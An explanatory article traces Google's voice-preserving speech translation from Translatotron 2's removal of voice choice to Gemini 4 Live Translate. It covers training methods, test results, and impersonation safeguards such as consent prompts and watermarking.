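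The "source speaker" is whoever is on the recording, who may not be the person using the model. The design does not check whether the speaker agreed to the translation or whether the recording is genuine. If the recording is fake, the model will still translate it. Even a translation made in good faith could mislead people, because listeners can easily mistake a translation error for something the speaker said when the voice sounds like the speaker's own.

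The restriction also applies only to this model. Google still had the cloning system that made the training data, which accepts any text and any voice sample and so allows the choice of voice that the team removed from Translatotron. Other developers could build translation models with a separate voice input, because the 2018 and 2019 papers had explained how speaker encoders work.

Still, removing an input is a more robust safeguard than forbidding people to use it. A usage policy works only if users obey it or the company catches those who don't, whereas removing the input limits both careless and malicious users. Restoring it would mean changing the network and retraining it, which takes expertise, data and access to the model. That is an obstacle for ordinary users of a translation service, but not for a skilled developer, who could use a different system anyway.

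### Cloned voices in a public dataset

CVSS, the dataset on which Google compared the Translatotrons with a new cascade, comes in two versions. Both are based on recordings that volunteers made for Common Voice, a project that collects speech for training speech recognisers. CVSS-C has 719 hours of English translations in a single synthetic voice, and CVSS-T has 784 hours in imitations of the volunteers' voices.

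Google made CVSS-T with a voice-cloning system like the one that produced Translatotron 2's training data, but with a better speaker encoder. Jia and colleagues trained the encoder on 122 million recordings from 240,000 people. Its error rate in speaker verification was 0.9%, compared with 2.5% for the 2018 version.

CVSS is free to download under a Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY 4.0), which allows commercial use and adaptation with credit to the source. Researchers can therefore train their own voice-preserving models without access to a cloning system. They don't have to keep Google's restriction, and could use the same data to train a model with a separate voice input. However, Google released the recordings but not the system that produced them, so the dataset alone doesn't let anyone generate new sentences in a chosen voice.

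The experiments on CVSS-T also show that a cascade can preserve voices. Google's cascade, which used voice cloning in its last step, scored 2.38 for similarity, compared with 2.24 for Translatotron 2, 2.34 for the first Translatotron and 2.35 for the training targets. Translatotron 2 sounded somewhat more natural than the cascade, scoring 3.80 to the cascade's 3.66. Translatotron 2 was distinctive in keeping the voice without a speaker encoder, which the cascade needed for every translation.

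### How the press and other researchers responded

The trade press had hardly mentioned impersonation in 2019, but in 2021 it gave the restriction a good deal of attention. In *Google's Translatotron 2 removes ability to deepfake voices*, VentureBeat wrote that the new model "solves the original issue". It also cited an estimate by the startup Deeptrace that the number of deepfakes online rose 330% between October 2019 and June 2020. MultiLingual was more careful, writing that Google "claimed to have solved this issue".

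Slator's *Google Speech-to-Speech Translation with Translatotron 2* pointed out that a choice of voices, which the restriction ruled out, could be useful in film and gaming. None of the three outlets reported an independent test.

An early version of *Translatotron 2*, quoted in MultiLingual, called the model "free from potential abuse such as creating spoofing audios". The final version claims only that the method "mitigates potential misuse", which fits the design better.

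Developers of later systems treat voice preservation itself as a risk. *UniSS* (2025), a paper on another translation model that keeps the speaker's voice, lists disinformation, fraud by impersonation and targeted harassment among the possible misuses. *Kraken* (2026) warns of unauthorised voice cloning and asks people to use the model only with the source speaker's explicit consent. This usage policy covers the speaker's consent, which Google's restriction does not address.

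Platnick, Abdelnour and colleagues (2024), in *Preset-Voice Matching for Privacy Regulated Speech-to-Speech Translation Systems*, went further than Google by not copying the input voice. They argue that voice cloning exposes the companies that distribute such systems to legal liability. Their software classifies a speaker by gender and one of five emotional states, then produces the translation in the voice of a consenting person from the matching category. It identified gender correctly in 94% to 97% of test recordings, but emotion in only 62% to 71%. The method protects speakers, but even with a correct match, listeners don't hear the speaker's own voice, which Translatotron 2 was designed to keep.

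## 2023 to 2026: Translatotron 3 and voice translation in Google's products

The first two Translatotrons learned from recordings of the same sentences in two languages, which are scarce. Most public datasets of this kind consist partly or wholly of speech synthesized from text, according to *Unsupervised speech-to-speech translation from monolingual data* (Nachmani and Ramanovich, 2023), Google's announcement of the third model. Synthesized speech doesn't reproduce the original speaker's pauses and changes of pace, so a model can't learn from it to preserve them.

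Translatotron 3 was trained instead on Spanish recordings and English recordings that were not translations of each other. Google calls such data "monolingual" and the method "unsupervised". Every recording came with a transcript, so the method still needs written text and would not work for a language without a writing system.

### Learning to translate without translations

The model uses one encoder, of the same design as Translatotron 2's, for both languages. Each language has its own decoder, which includes a speech synthesizer. Half of the encoder's output represents the words, and the other half is free to carry other information, such as the speaker's voice.

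The half for words depends on MUSE, a method of matching vocabulary across languages. MUSE represents each word as a list of numbers, called a word embedding, based on the company the word keeps in ordinary text. It then lines up the embeddings of two languages, without a dictionary, so that words with similar meanings have similar numbers. "Perro" and "dog" end up close together. During training, a penalty pushes the encoder's output towards the embeddings of the words in the transcript:

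L_MUSE = (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − mᵢ‖²

Here n is the number of words, mᵢ is the MUSE embedding of word i, and eᵢ is the word half of the encoder's output at position i.

In the first phase of training, the model only reconstructs speech. It receives a recording's spectrogram with random blocks hidden, and the decoder for the recording's language has to reproduce the whole recording. The reconstruction loss adds up the errors in the spectrogram, the total duration and the phonemes, as in Translatotron 2.

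The second phase adds back-translation, a technique from text translation. Suppose the recording is "el perro duerme" (the dog sleeps):

1. The encoder reads the Spanish, and the English decoder turns the result into English speech. Early in training, this might be "the dog eats". The model has no correct English version for comparison.
2. The same encoder reads the English speech.
3. The Spanish decoder turns the new encoding back into Spanish, perhaps "el perro come".
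4. The training process compares this with the original recording and its phonemes, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

English recordings make the same round trip through Spanish. The model could complete a round trip without translating, by encoding Spanish speech as English-sounding noises that its Spanish decoder can reverse. The reconstruction and MUSE losses, which still apply in this phase, make that harder because they tie the encoding to real words. When Nachmani and colleagues removed the MUSE loss, the model scored only 6.22 BLEU from Spanish to English. Removing the reconstruction or back-translation loss lowered the score the most.

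The method also encourages the model to keep the speaker's voice. The target is always the original recording, so the model does best if it preserves information about the voice when translating into the other language and back. Translatotron 2 needed a voice-cloning system to create targets that matched the input voice.

### What the tests found

For the first test, the team split Google's conversational dataset in half so that the Spanish and English no longer formed pairs, and synthesized all the speech. The other two tests used sentences from Common Voice, one with synthetic speech and the other with the volunteers' recordings. The baseline was a cascade that was also trained without translations.

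| Spanish to English | BLEU, cascade | BLEU, Translatotron 3 | Naturalness (MOS), cascade | Naturalness (MOS), Translatotron 3 | Voice similarity, cascade | Voice similarity, Translatotron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational, synthetic speech | 6.13 | 24.27 | 3.24 | 4.20 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| Common Voice, synthetic speech | 10.48 | 14.25 | 3.36 | 4.13 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Common Voice, real speech | 9.92 | 10.67 | 3.30 | 4.21 | 0.17 | 0.34 |

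The paper lists the last BLEU score as 10.76 in its table but 10.67 in its text. Only 10.67 matches the team's reported gain of 0.75.

On real speech, Translatotron 3 beat the cascade in translation quality by less than a point, although Nachmani and Ramanovich write that it won "by large margins in every aspect we measured". The cascade was also a weak baseline, because it replaced each word with its nearest neighbour among the other language's embeddings. Researchers had published better ways to translate text without paired data in 2018, and these already used back-translation. The comparison therefore can't show whether translating speech directly helped or whether the gain came only from back-translation. The naturalness ratings have a similar problem, since listeners also considered how coherent the speech was.

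Models trained on paired data did much better than Translatotron 3 from Spanish to English. Translatotron 3 scored 14.25, while Nachmani and colleagues list a four-language average of 25.4 for Translatotron 2, which scored 30.1 on Spanish alone. From English to Spanish, Translatotron 3 came within 1.5 points of TranSpeech, a supervised model that scored 14.94, but the team listed no other supervised score for that direction. Spanish and English have plenty of paired data, so the method would be more useful for languages that don't. The team named such languages as future work.

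The team measured voice similarity by running each recording and its translation through a speaker encoder and calculating the cosine between the two embeddings. A cosine of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. The cascade, which used random voices, scored about 0.16. Translatotron 3 scored 0.56 to 0.65 on synthetic speech but only 0.34 on real speech, so it preserved some of a real speaker's voice, but much less than it did of a synthetic one. No listeners judged the similarity. The Translatotron 2 team had found that speaker encoders also respond to echo and noise, so recording conditions may explain part of the drop.

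Translatotron 3 has no separate voice input either, but its paper doesn't discuss spoofing, and this restriction seems to be a by-product of the training method.

### From research models to live calls

Other researchers at Google did not adopt the restriction. *AudioPaLM* (Rubenstein et al., 2023) describes a language model that handles both text and speech and can translate speech into another language using a voice copied from a short spoken prompt. The prompt serves the same purpose as the voice sample in the 2019 Translatotron, and it can come from someone other than the person being translated.

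The Translatotrons process a whole recording before translating it, which is too slow for a conversation. Misiunas and Ablavatski (2025), in *Real-time speech-to-speech translation*, describe a direct model that translates while the person is still talking. Google built it into the Pixel 10 phone and Google Meet, its video-calling service. Earlier live cascades lagged 4 to 5 seconds and spoke the translation in a general-purpose voice. The new model imitates the speaker's voice and has a delay of 2 seconds, plus computation time.

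To make the training data, Google's software transcribes a recording of one speaker, translates the transcript and synthesizes the translation in a voice like the speaker's. Translatotron 2 was also trained on voice-matched synthetic speech, although the 2025 announcement doesn't mention the Translatotrons.

The attention to timing is new. The software works out when the speaker says each word and when its translation occurs in the synthetic speech. It discards examples in which the translation doesn't meet the delay requirement and uses the remaining matches to guide training.

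The model's two main parts are an encoder, which summarises the last 10 seconds of speech, and a decoder, which uses that summary and its own previous output to predict the next piece of the translation. The model produces audio tokens, which are codes for short pieces of sound, whereas the Translatotrons produced a spectrogram. A tenth of a second of audio typically takes 16 tokens. At each step the decoder also predicts a piece of text, which helps guide the audio and lets the engineers calculate BLEU without a speech recogniser. This text prediction resembles Translatotron 2's use of phonemes.

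The engineers can lengthen the delay by moving the target speech later in the training examples. A longer delay improves the translation because the model receives more of the sentence before translating it, but it makes conversation more awkward. A two-second delay suited the five languages Google started with: Spanish, German, French, Italian and Portuguese, each to and from English. Languages whose word order differs greatly from English need a more flexible delay. The Pixel 10 also used a cascade to cover more languages.

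To limit misuse, Google tells the user before each session that the translation is synthetic. The design that Misiunas and Ablavatski describe also has a restriction much like Translatotron 2's, because the voice comes from the speech the model is translating. The notice can't help someone who hasn't seen it and later hears a copy of the audio.

Meet also asks for consent, which Translatotron 2's design had no means of checking. According to *Learn about Speech Translation*, Google's help page for the version with five languages, the feature translates people's speech in a voice like their own only after they allow it. They can withdraw permission at any time, and a badge shows everyone in the meeting that translation is on. Meet doesn't translate the speech of anyone under 18. The feature doesn't work in live streams or Meet's own recordings, which makes it a little harder for the imitated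 voices to spread beyond the call.

The help page also warns of errors, including unexpected accents and changes in voice style, especially when different people speak. People in a conference room with Meet hardware can listen to translations but can't have their own speech translated. Google doesn't give a reason, but it would be hard for a model to match each voice when several people share one microphone.

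### Gemini and the watermark

Google then moved live translation to Gemini, its family of general-purpose AI models. *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions* introduced a test version for headphones in the Translate app. In June 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Live Translate in the app and offered it to developers. The model automatically detects more than 70 languages and stays a few seconds behind the speaker.

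Google says in *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* that the model preserves the speaker's "intonation, pacing and pitch", a narrower claim than it made for the 2025 model. A translation could keep all three features without closely imitating the speaker's voice, since two people can speak at the same pitch and pace and still be easy to tell apart.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), the model's technical summary, warns that the model's voice may shift after long pauses or stay the same when several people speak in quick succession. In a fast discussion, a listener could attribute words to the wrong speaker. Translatotron 2 had a similar problem with voices before the team trained it on joined recordings.

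Google's main new safeguard was SynthID, an inaudible watermark that it adds to all audio its models generate. Someone who becomes suspicious of a recording can check it for the watermark if they have access to detection software, but the watermark doesn't alert a listener during a call.

A SynthID mark indicates that one of Google's models produced the audio. Like Translatotron 2's restriction, it doesn't show that the original recording was genuine or that the speaker agreed. Speech without a mark may also be fake, because a forger can use a system that doesn't add one.

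The value of the watermark also depends on whether it survives compression, editing, background noise and re-recording through a loudspeaker. Google says the watermark keeps AI-generated content detectable, but the launch announcement contains no test results. Removing the voice input from Translatotron 2 limited what the model could produce, whereas a watermark can only help people identify audio that already exists.

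In October, Google made the Gemini model more widely available in Meet and expanded Meet's speech translation to 63 languages (Google, 2026). The old version allowed only one pair of languages per meeting. Participants can now speak any of the 63 in the same meeting, and each hears the others in the language they prefer. Participants still choose whether Meet translates their speech for others. Google says it doesn't store voice data or train models on users' voices.

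### Gemini 4 and the return of chosen voices

Google announced the next version, Gemini 4 Live Translate, on 2 December 2026. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) presented it together with Gemini 4 Live, a model for spoken conversation. Google had earlier said that SynthID covers all audio from its models, so the watermark should apply to both.

The translation model starts speaking sooner than its predecessor, but that doesn't make it faster throughout. GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) reports Google's results on 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs:

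| | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Gemini 4 Live Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the translation starts | 3.20 s | 1.83 s |
| Average delay for each word | 4.00 s | 4.81 s |
| Translation quality (0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The second row measures the time from the end of a word in the original to the start of its counterpart in the translation. The new model has a shorter delay before its first sound but a longer average delay before each word. The extra context from that longer delay may partly explain its better quality score, which came from an automated evaluation of errors. None of these figures is directly comparable with the 2025 model's 2-second delay, which didn't include computation time.

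Google also makes a stronger claim about the voice than it did in June. McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*, reports that Google says the new translation model has the highest speaker similarity and produces consistent voices. More consistent voices would address a weakness Google had acknowledged in the previous model, but McNeal gives no similarity score or results from independent listeners.

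Developers can replace the speaker's voice with one of the more than 2,000 preset voices Google added for both Gemini 4 models. With a preset, as in Platnick and colleagues' software, the translation doesn't imitate the speaker. Developers still have less choice than with the 2019 Translatotron, which accepted a sample of anyone's voice.

Google offers that wider choice in other products. McNeal reports that Gemini 4 Live, the conversational model, lets developers replicate a custom voice. Google's developer guide *Voice replication* describes a similar feature for text-to-speech. A developer can replicate a speaker's voice and save it under a persistent ID for later use, much as a service built on the first Translatotron could have stored a speaker embedding. How easily someone could misuse this depends on how Google checks that the speaker has consented.

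Gemini 4 Live Translate produces text as well as audio, according to TrustList's summary of the model's specifications, *Gemini 4 Live Translate*. A developer could therefore pass the translated text to the text-to-speech system and have it read in a replicated voice. This cascade would bring back the choice of voice that Google removed from Translatotron in 2021.
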